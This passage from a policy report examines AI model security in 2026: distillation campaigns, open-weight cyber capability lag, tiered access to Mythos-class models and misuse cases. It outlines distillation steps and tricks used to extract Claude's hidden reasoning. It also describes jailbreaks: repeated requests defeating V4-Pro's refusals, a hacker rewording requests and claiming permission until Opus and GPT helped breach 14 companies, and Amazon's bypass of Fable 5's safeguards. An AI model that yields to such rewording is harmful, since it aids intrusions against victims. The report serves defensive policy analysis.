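These ratings are the researchers' judgements, since nobody has tried any of the three regimes on AI labs. The White House's ban on Anthropic's products is a reason to doubt the second regime, because a lab that cannot sell to the government has no commercial reason to seek its authorisation. The third depends on rivals agreeing to strict rules for themselves, but Mitch and colleagues expect the rivals would keep the rules lenient to attract members.

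Mandatory standards face objections too. Strict rules could slow innovation and shut out small companies, although Mitch and colleagues would scale the requirements to each developer's risk and resources. A US law would also impose burdens on American labs that Chinese labs would not face. But Chinese labs also benefit from theft, and a law that stopped them from getting American weights and methods might do more to protect the American lead than to weaken it.

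Inspectors could also end up checking paperwork instead of security. The CIA network from which the Vault 7 tools were stolen had met every requirement then in force. Mitch and colleagues' proposal partly addresses this by having government teams try to break into the labs, which would reveal weaknesses that a checklist misses. The proposal also calls for publicly naming labs that fail to comply. This would put pressure on them, but thieves would also learn which labs to attack, so a regulator should probably wait to name a lab until it has fixed the problem.

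The case for a mandatory standard is strongest at SL3 and for much of SL4, because most of the necessary measures exist and the main obstacle is that no lab wants to accept the delay alone. If a law required SL5 today, labs would need chips that nobody sells and staff vetting that private companies may be unable to do. For that level, governments can do more by helping to develop the missing technology, as Nevo's proposed national sprint would, or by rewarding early investment. Thiergart has suggested offering cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules to labs that reach a given security level. Labs already compete for power and new data centres, so these rewards could make strong security a competitive advantage.

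## How rivals reproduce a capability: distillation and open-weight release

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Guarding the teacher's weights doesn't prevent this, because the lab still has to send answers to its customers, who can save them. If the developer then publishes the student's weights, the copied abilities also reach people who could not have run a distillation campaign themselves.

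### How distillation works

Labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. A developer that distils a competitor's model without permission uses much the same method:

1. It opens accounts with the competitor or buys access from a reseller.
2. It writes many prompts that call for the skills it wants, such as fixing bugs or planning a long task.
3. It saves the teacher's answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them.
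4. It discards poor answers, often after asking the teacher or another model to grade them.
5. It trains the student to predict the saved answers one token at a time, which is called supervised fine-tuning.
6. It may then have the student attempt new tasks and reinforce whatever succeeds, which is called reinforcement learning. The teacher can supply the tasks, the grades or both.

Fine-tuning penalises the student for assigning low probability to the teacher's words. If the student gives probability *p* to the token that the teacher wrote, the penalty is −ln *p*, which is about 2.3 when *p* is 10% and 0.1 when *p* is 90%. Training adjusts the student's weights to lower the total penalty over a large set of the teacher's answers, and the student gradually learns to respond as the teacher would, even to prompts outside the set.

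Distillation does not require a break-in. Google describes the attacker as having "legitimate access" to the model, although many of the accounts attackers use are fraudulent.

The teacher's reasoning is especially useful to the student because it shows how to reach an answer. Anthropic therefore gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning and a coded reference to the full version. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several ways around this. One lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting the reasoning, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked. Another asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages. Moonshot and DeepSeek, two Chinese developers, saved the coded reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full text.

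Anthropic responded with a safeguard in its Fable 5.1 model that stops new accounts from editing the messages that precede the reasoning. In October the security company Xint reported a similar problem at OpenAI, where a flaw in the process for compacting conversations let researchers move reasoning traces between models, which could make distillation cheaper (Townsend, 2026, in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*).

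The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that distillation is hard to detect because each method also has innocent uses. For example, a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning looks ordinary. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains that the company looks for tens of thousands of variations on such a prompt coming from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

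### The campaigns against American labs

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Chinese developers reach it through resellers known as "transfer stations", which pass on requests through large pools of accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of other customers. According to Lawfare, students, professors and programmers also buy access this way, and when forged documents fail, agents in this market recruit real people in poor countries to pass identity checks. A lab that blocks one distiller therefore leaves the resellers in business, because they have many other customers.

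In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a June letter it accused Alibaba of generating another 28.8 million through almost 25,000 accounts (Ofonagoro (2026), in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). The figures Anthropic gave in September were much higher.

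| Lab | Exchanges disclosed in February 2026 | Exchanges disclosed in September 2026 | Rough daily average for the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | 200,000 |
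| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given | Unknown |
| SenseTime | None | No count given | Unknown |

These totals are not counts of training examples. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, and Moonshot showed its customers Claude's answers as if its own model had written them. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. This traffic is hard to recognise because real users wrote the prompts.

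On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint warning (NSA, 2026) accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports their claim that the well-known $5.6 million figure for training a DeepSeek model left out the cost of data obtained by distillation. The agencies thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but did not accuse it of directing them.

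None of the six firms answered The Next Web's requests for comment. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The embassy had dismissed similar White House claims in April as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax also had not publicly responded to Anthropic's February accusations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

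The evidence that large campaigns took place is strong, though nearly all of it comes from the accusers. Anthropic traced some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Just Security notes that OpenAI and Google reported similar activity against their own models. Five of the six firms named in the government warning also appear in Anthropic's September report, but this is only partly independent confirmation because OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for the government's investigation (Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026)).

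The agencies' claim about Anthropic's Fable 5 looks weaker. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, they said Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train its Kimi K2 and K3 models. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, withdrew it three days later under a US government order, and restored it on 1 July. British and American testers published results for K3 on 23 July. Moonshot therefore had less than four weeks of access before those results, so Fable 5 could have influenced only the last stages of K3's training.

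American companies also disagree about what the government should do. On 24 July Nvidia published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, asking policymakers not to confuse distillation, which it called an essential technique, with the unauthorised taking of data. The companies wanted targeted legal and commercial remedies instead of sweeping limits. Both sides have something to gain, since Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs and Nvidia sells chips to people who train and run open models.

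### AISI's measurement of the lag

The diffusion lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, measured this lag for Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in the spring. AISI chose these two Chinese models because each was a candidate for the best open-weight hacking model at its release.

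The institute first gave both models 70 of its narrow tasks. Eighteen were suitable for a technical person with little security knowledge, and eight required more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, each capped at the institute's usual 2.5 million tokens. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older. These pairings stayed the same when the institute ran the full set of 96 tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens.

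Both models did worse on the simulated networks. On The Last Ones, the 32-step corporate network, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not a leading model for hacking even when new.

AISI concluded that open-weight models trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. The newer range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, which evidently lagged by more than seven months on the networks. The estimate depends on two models, so one unusually good or late release could have changed it considerably.

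Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A network attack that used 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. At these prices, an attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the cost of one attack with Opus. The lower price helps most against many weak targets, since repeated attempts add little if the model keeps getting stuck at the same step. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, and someone running a model privately would pay for hardware instead.

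V4-Pro's safeguards barely hindered the testers. The model sometimes refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, but the testers got past these refusals by repeating the request a few times.

The study probably underestimates the open-weight models slightly, because AISI made no special effort to get the best out of them. AISI also had few networks to test on and treated those results as weaker evidence. When an attack stalled, it was unclear whether the model lacked hacking skill or had just lost track of a long plan.

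The most important limit is that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched closed models from before April 2026. AISI warned that its estimate does not predict when open-weight models will match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, which improved unusually sharply on their predecessors. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) reports DeepSeek's own estimate that V4 trailed the leading models by three to six months. That estimate has the same problem, because the gap in ability can widen while the lag in months stays steady if closed models improve suddenly.

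### Kimi K3 and exploit writing

The joint test of Kimi K3 by Britain's AISI and its American government counterpart, CAISI, suggests that the gap was much wider for difficult exploits. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, the test of exploit writing, while leading American models averaged 76.2%.

This result is compatible with AISI's estimate of the lag, because the tests measure different skills. A junior security worker could do many of the narrow tasks, whereas in ExploitBench the model must defeat a modern browser's protections. By the summer, a criminal attacking neglected networks could therefore get most of what they needed from an open-weight model, but someone attacking an updated browser still had good reason to want a closed one.

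That may already have changed. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the model scored 81.0% on a test of exploit writing, up from 33% for K3. The test was probably ExploitBench, because K3's score is so close to the 32.2% in the joint assessment. If so, an open-weight model passed the July average for leading American models in less than four months.

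It would also mean that open-weight models took about seven months to roughly match the April models. That would be at the upper end of AISI's range and near the early end of the 6 to 12 months that Anthropic's researchers had predicted in May. Closed models were still ahead, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench in September, but because that is the maximum score, the test can no longer measure the size of the gap.

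### How much hacking skill distillation carries over

Nobody has published an experiment that directly tests how distillation affects hacking ability by training two otherwise identical models, one with a rival's outputs and one without, and comparing how well they hack. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can help a student model acquire dangerous cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contain little about hacking, but it gave no figures. The claim is plausible because models' hacking ability comes largely from general skill at coding and reasoning, which most of these distillation campaigns sought.

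The clearest attempt to copy hacking skill itself came from Zhipu. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu's researchers used public records of software flaws to build practice challenges, then collected solutions from the top model of an American lab that Anthropic did not name. They used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. They had first tried Fable, but gave up because its cyber safeguards spoiled the results. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees chose the other two models because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

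Safeguards on a public model can therefore make it less useful for distillation. But when several labs have similar models, a distiller can use the least guarded one, so a careful lab gets little benefit from its restraint. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which it sells to the general public. Restricting access to a model probably protects it from large-scale distillation, because a campaign needs thousands of accounts, which are hard to hide among a short list of approved customers.

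Kimi K3 is evidence that distillation has limits. If the American agencies are right, Moonshot distilled 18 models to train K2 and K3, yet K3 scored less than half the American average on ExploitBench. Perhaps the teacher models refused to write exploits, or K3 could not learn such long and exact work from examples. K3.1 Pro scored much higher three months later, but that doesn't settle whether distillation is limited, because Moonshot may have improved the model by distillation, its own training or both.

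A student model can also learn hacking without a teacher model. A program can check whether an exploit works, so a lab can let its model try thousands of times on publicly known flaws and reinforce the successes. A teacher's examples help a weak student get started, since there is nothing to reinforce until the student succeeds. After that, the student's own practice and the lab's computing power probably matter more than the teacher's examples.

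Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, doubts that distillation from closed models explains the strength of open ones. The best open-weight models are now good enough to serve as teachers, so developers don't need to use Claude or GPT. Open-weight models may also be easier to distil from, because developers can modify them. Developers can also see the probability an open-weight teacher gives to every possible next token, which provides more information for training the student than the finished text does. If Lambert is right, blocking every fraudulent account today would slow other developers less than it would have in 2024.

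### Removing security data before release

A developer can try to make a model worse at hacking before publishing its weights. The usual safeguard, training the model to refuse harmful requests, is weak here because anyone with the weights can train it to comply. Removing hacking material from the training data should work better because the model then lacks the skill or has less of it.

Moonshot reported that removing cyberattack material cut K3.1 Pro's exploit score from 90.5% to 81.0%. The filtered model fails twice as often, on 19% of the test instead of 9.5%. But K3 had scored only 33%, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement from K3 to K3.1 Pro. This result would be expected if hacking ability comes mainly from general coding skill, which Moonshot had good reason to keep.

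Nobody appears to have published an independent test of K3.1 Pro's hacking ability since its weights came out. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Removing the data has evidently not made it uncompetitive, so other developers could do the same without losing many customers.

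There is also no public test of whether further training restores what Moonshot removed. The closest evidence concerns biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained small models from scratch without material on biological threats, then tried to teach them that material. The models resisted 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of it, much longer than models with other safeguards had. But they could still use the information when it was in the prompt.

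Hacking skill is probably easier to restore than knowledge of dangerous biology, which depends on particular facts, many of them rare. Writing an exploit depends largely on careful reasoning about code, which K3.1 Pro already does well. The missing material is mostly public, and a program can grade the model's attempts. Retraining a model of this size still takes good engineers and many specialised chips, so an ordinary criminal gang might not manage it. But only one group has to succeed, because it can publish the restored weights for everyone else.

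### Whether restricting closed models is still worthwhile

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, published in June, cybersecurity writer Tom Uren (2026) argues that restricting access to dangerous models has already failed. He cites a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker gave vague instructions and the models handled the technical work. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time the hacker got his way by rewording the request and insisting that he had permission. Uren thinks the man could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, on his own computer. Uren calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on better security.

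In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe emphasises the privacy that open-weight models give attackers. Attackers who use a closed model leave a record of their methods and targets with its developer, whereas GLM-5.2 can run on eight of Nvidia's H200 chips in a private building, where nobody keeps such records. Saxe expects a black market in access to open-weight models without safeguards, much like the existing markets for malware and stolen passwords. He wants as many defenders as possible to have the best closed models, even if some attackers also get access.

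Saxe may have overestimated both GLM-5.2 and the deterrent effect of records. He cites reports that the model was about as good as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but AISI found it closer to Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Criminals and suspected state groups also kept using Claude despite the records. Anthropic's September report covers attacks up to August, two months after GLM-5.2 came out. The attackers included a Russian espionage operation and affiliates of the extortion gang ShinyHunters. They either found Claude more capable or convenient, or did not expect anyone to stop them.

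AISI argues for delay because the lag gives defenders with the best closed models time to prepare before similar models become available without safeguards. How much this helps depends on how quickly they can act. In a six-month lag, an organisation that installs updates every quarter gets two chances to fix flaws the closed models have found, while one that updates once a year may get none. If the lag is four months, the organisation that updates quarterly may get only one.

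Uren's argument is convincing for routine hacking. The man in Addis Ababa did not need a frontier model to exploit the flaws he did, and restricting Mythos would not have protected his victims. His argument is less convincing for hardened targets, where K3 trailed badly in July. A few months' delay let browser makers and operating-system developers fix many serious flaws that an open-weight model might otherwise have found first, and their users receive those fixes automatically.

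However long the lag lasts, a lab that gives its model only to selected organisations denies the others that time to prepare, and they may include the hospitals and water companies that most need it. Saxe's proposal would give more of them time to prepare, but attackers who could get past the lab's safeguards would gain access at the same time. I think a short restriction on the most capable models is worth having if the lab uses the time to give more defenders access. Once the diffusion lag is over, the restriction protects nobody, because attackers can download a similar model.

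### What export controls can and cannot reach

American export controls cannot recall published weights. US export rules generally exempt published software and technology, and American law gives the government no direct way to stop a Chinese company from posting weights on a Chinese website. A January 2025 rule would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted open ones, and the Trump administration withdrew it that May. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

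Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of chips, and Anthropic argues that distillation on an industrial scale needs advanced chips too. Controls on chips can therefore slow a rival lab's work on its next model, but they do much less to stop someone from using an existing one. A criminal who needs eight H200s to run GLM-5.2 can rent them or buy them second-hand, and compressed versions need fewer.

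Export restrictions can have little effect even on a lab, as Zhipu's case shows. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, which bars American firms from supplying it with controlled technology without a licence. Seventeen months later Zhipu released GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking that AISI had tested. The listing may still have delayed the model or made it more expensive.

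According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, existing controls do not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation. Just Security discusses using the Entity List and financial sanctions against companies that engage in it. These would hurt Alibaba, which has a large international business, more than a lab that earns nearly all its money in China. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. A government that wanted to punish distillation would have the same difficulty deciding which uses of a model's answers to forbid.

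The government can also treat access to a closed model as an export, as it did in its June order to Anthropic. That could limit what distillers collect from American companies, but it has no effect on a student model that is already public. The government could tell American cloud companies and websites not to host the most dangerous open-weight models, which would inconvenience casual users. Determined attackers would download copies elsewhere, while American defenders who obeyed the rule would lose a cheap tool for testing their own networks.

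## Restricting who may use the most capable models

Until open-weight models catch up, a lab can decide who uses its strongest model. Anthropic and OpenAI do this with access tiers, which set who may use each model and with which safeguards. In April 2026, only about 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview. By December, both companies ran tiered schemes that admitted far more people, and the US government had briefly imposed its own restriction.

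### From Project Glasswing to graded access

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April with 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to its Mythos Preview model to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), members would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage, after which members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security groups.

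On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, for a total of roughly 200. It chose them mainly for how much damage an attack on them could do. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most of the new members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

A week later Anthropic began selling one model as two products that differ only in their safeguards, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for Glasswing members. Fable 5 runs alongside classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. When a classifier flags a request about hacking, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user receives a notice. Anthropic reported at launch that its classifiers, which also cover biology, chemistry and distillation, triggered this switch in fewer than 5% of sessions.

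Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic set Fable 5's to block many requests that are probably harmless. As a result, someone who narrowly evades the classifier usually gets only harmless help. The extra blocking hinders programmers and security staff whose ordinary work looks suspicious.

In Anthropic's tests of these safeguards, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. AISI, however, made progress towards one in a brief test. An outside tester also tried harmful requests with 30 publicly known tricks, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. These were single messages, which are easier to judge than a long project whose steps each look innocent.

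Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept this division when it updated both models in September. On 6 October it extended its Cyber Verification Program to Mythos, having previously covered only its Opus and Sonnet models. The programme now has three tiers, and Glasswing's members are moving to the highest.

OpenAI admitted more people from the start. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to open Trusted Access for Cyber to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams that passed its checks. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak and divides it into two tiers, Blue and Red. After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular staff or projects, and in most of OpenAI's products the user then has to select it for each request,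 so routine work continues under the normal safeguards.

Google is harder to compare. It is a Glasswing partner, and its cloud service sells Claude under Anthropic's tiers. In April 2025 it offered selected organisations its own experimental security model, Sec-Gemini, but that was a year before models as capable as Mythos Preview appeared.

The table summarises the rules in late 2026, as given in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and in OpenAI's guide to Daybreak.

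| Tier | Who qualifies | Identity and security checks | What the lab logs | Safeguards lifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals on paid plans | Photo ID and sometimes a live selfie for individuals; registration details for organisations; multi-factor login | Anthropic keeps usage data, and staff can review automated flags; some customers have an exemption | Those on malware analysis, incident response and confirming flaws |
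| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations whose staff test systems by attacking them; up to 75 users | As above, plus proof of past work, background checks and company-controlled devices | Same | Also those on writing exploits and authorised attacks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Teams that test critical systems such as power grids; up to 25 users | As above, plus a review involving the US government | Same | Also those on attacking critical infrastructure with permission |
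| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults on eligible paid plans, organisations and governments | Identity check and a hardware security key for individuals; separate review for organisations | Approval does not include an exemption from data retention | Fewer refusals on some models, such as GPT-6 Sol |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Review of the organisation and its planned work | Same | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra; access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |
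| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with a further approval | As above, plus a list of permitted internet addresses | Same, with a separate safety process for customers whose data OpenAI does not keep | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Cyber |

Every Anthropic tier now includes Mythos models. An independent researcher can apply with a passport, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. In April, the same researcher could not get access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic has therefore moved from restricting who may use Mythos to restricting what Mythos will do for each user, and the scheme now depends much more on the classifiers.

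Identity checks make it harder to open an account under a false name, and hardware keys make it harder to take over an honest user's account. Neither stops a real person from applying on someone else's behalf, which agents who sell Claude access in China already pay people to do. Identity checks can also fail because of technical faults. OpenAI found one in its verification process, removed some individuals' Blue access and asked them to apply again. It did not say how many people it removed or whether anyone ineligible had gained access.

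### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

Anthropic's restricted tier failed on its first day, when members of a private channel on the chat service Discord gained access to the model. The group collected information about unreleased AI models, and one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reports that the group worked out where the new model was with the help of details about Anthropic's past practices. Hackers had obtained these details in a breach at Mercor, a startup that helps AI companies train their models.

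On 7 April, the day of the Glasswing announcement, the group guessed Mythos Preview's web address from the pattern Anthropic had used for other models. The contractor's employee helped them reach the model through the contractor's systems. They used it regularly for two weeks and gave Bloomberg News screenshots and a live demonstration as proof. Bloomberg published the story on 21 April.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to its Mythos model through one of its vendors' environments. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the company had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that vendor. The group that gained access said it was acting out of curiosity, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that it had not used the model for cyberattacks. Both claims originate with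 the group, though no attack has been publicly linked to it.

It is unclear when the access ended. On 23 April Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote, citing Bloomberg, that the group still had it. Anthropic's statement gave no date or method for cutting it off. The wording suggests that Anthropic learned of the intrusion from Bloomberg rather than from its own monitoring. If so, the group might have continued for much longer if it had not gone to the press.

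A web address is hard to keep secret, especially when it follows a pattern. A correct guess would have been useless if Anthropic's servers had accepted requests for Mythos Preview only from named people at approved organisations. The Next Web describes the failure as a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and those at the vendor. Trenchant's air-gapped network had a similar weakness, since it kept out strangers but did too little to guard against an insider.

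Anthropic's current rules would make this route harder, whether or not the April case prompted them. An organisation with Red Team Access can add only members of the team named in its application. API keys, which let a program use the model, are easy to share, so customers in the two higher tiers must turn them off on Anthropic's own developer platform. Customers with Defense Access must stop using them by 15 December. However, these rules apply to customers, and a contractor who works on Anthropic's models may have another way to access them.

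David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a Discord group could get in, China already had. That is possible, but the case is weak evidence for it because the group needed a member with inside access, and nobody has reported a state doing the same.

### Misuse of ordinary accounts

Most known attackers have not needed a restricted model. In 2025 Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* notes that the hackers' tools were fairly unsophisticated and that only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. The hackers had told Claude that it was helping a security firm with defensive tests. Anthropic said it noticed the activity in mid-September, then spent ten days banning accounts as it identified them and warning the targets. Its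 monitoring caught the campaign while it was under way, but after some of the break-ins.

Outsiders discovered the next two cases because the attackers were careless. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes a server that its operator had left open to the internet. It held more than 13,000 files from a large operation that stole passwords and other credentials. The operator used Claude Code and OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to fix problems and improve data collection. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* reports more than 900 successful exploits and dates the server's activity to September 2025 or earlier, at least seven months before the researchers published in April 2026. It is uncertain how much of the harm depended on Claude, since credential thieves ran similar operations before AI models could help them.

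The other case is the young man in Addis Ababa who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. OALABS, a security research group, reconstructed his work from a copy of the files he kept on a hacked machine. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, Claude drafted a "PENTEST-REPORT" for each successful break-in, as a professional tester would, but included an estimate of what the stolen data was worth. Most of the refusals came at this stage, when the hacker asked how to make money from the data. Claude and OpenAI's Codex often flagged this as a question a legitimate tester would not ask.

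By then he was already inside the companies' systems. He eventually got his answer too, a list that included extortion, selling the data and stealing money directly. The logs contain no evidence that he made any money.

The models had little chance of recognising the earlier steps as criminal. Testers and criminals ask for the same scans and exploits, but testers have the target's permission. Uren concludes from this case that a lab cannot tell the two apart without knowing the user's intent. He takes this as a reason to give up on restricting models, but it is also the best argument for tiered access. An identity check and evidence of past work give a lab some of the context that a request lacks. Under the current rules, an anonymous customer can't get the most dangerous help just by insisting that he is running an authorised test.

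An older model without safeguards that block cyber requests remains useful for routine attacks for as long as the lab sells it. Anthropic noted in June that Opus 4.6 had no such safeguards.

Labs also have to keep records to spot an attack spread over many requests. Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its Mythos-class models, including Fable 5, for 30 days, and said it would not use the data for training. Some businesses dislike this because their requests contain confidential code. Anthropic exempts some customers and plans to let eligible customers store the data in cloud systems they control. Each exemption makes it harder for Anthropic to reconstruct an attack, so it matters how carefully the company chooses who gets one.

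### Access set by the government

The government's first attempt to set the order in which groups get access to the most capable models was voluntary. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), in the Federal Register, which President Trump signed on 2 June, asks developers to let the government examine these models early. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) explains that the government gets up to 30 days with such a model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. Those partners then get early access too, partly to protect critical infrastructure. Some industry officials had wanted a 14-day limit.

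The order thus gives government testers access before the defenders who run hospitals and power stations. A month of testing might reveal a weak safeguard before criminals find it. It could also shorten the defenders' head start, since rival labs keep working during that month and open-weight models are only 4 to 7 months behind. If the NSA uses Mythos for offensive work, as the Financial Times reported, early access could help its hackers as well as the government's testers.

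Ten days after signing the order, the administration used compulsory powers instead. On 12 June, it sent Anthropic an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not check users' nationality at login, so it shut off both models for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

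The government had acted on a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and already known, and that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but under a law that sets out a clear and fair process.

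*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic then repeated the experiment with other models, and that all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Anthropic's small, cheap Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, an attacker lost nothing useful when Fable 5 became unavailable. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in the outcome, and the government has not published its reasons.

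On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying the government had worked closely with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. His wording suggests licensing, although the June order had set up a voluntary scheme.

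Before the models returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which makes the product slightly worse for honest users. Both they and attackers could get the blocked help elsewhere.

Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's technique would presumably have scored low on added capability. A government that used such a scale could reserve shutdowns for jailbreaks that give attackers capabilities they don't already have.

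The shutdown hurt defenders more than attackers, although Anthropic's other models stayed available and Glasswing members presumably went back to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's current identity checks still would not let it exclude only foreigners, because it accepts driving licences, which usually do not show nationality. When it verifies an organisation, it checks the business but not each employee's citizenship. If the government issued a similar directive now, Anthropic might have to shut everyone out again.

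### Large firms, allies and small maintainers

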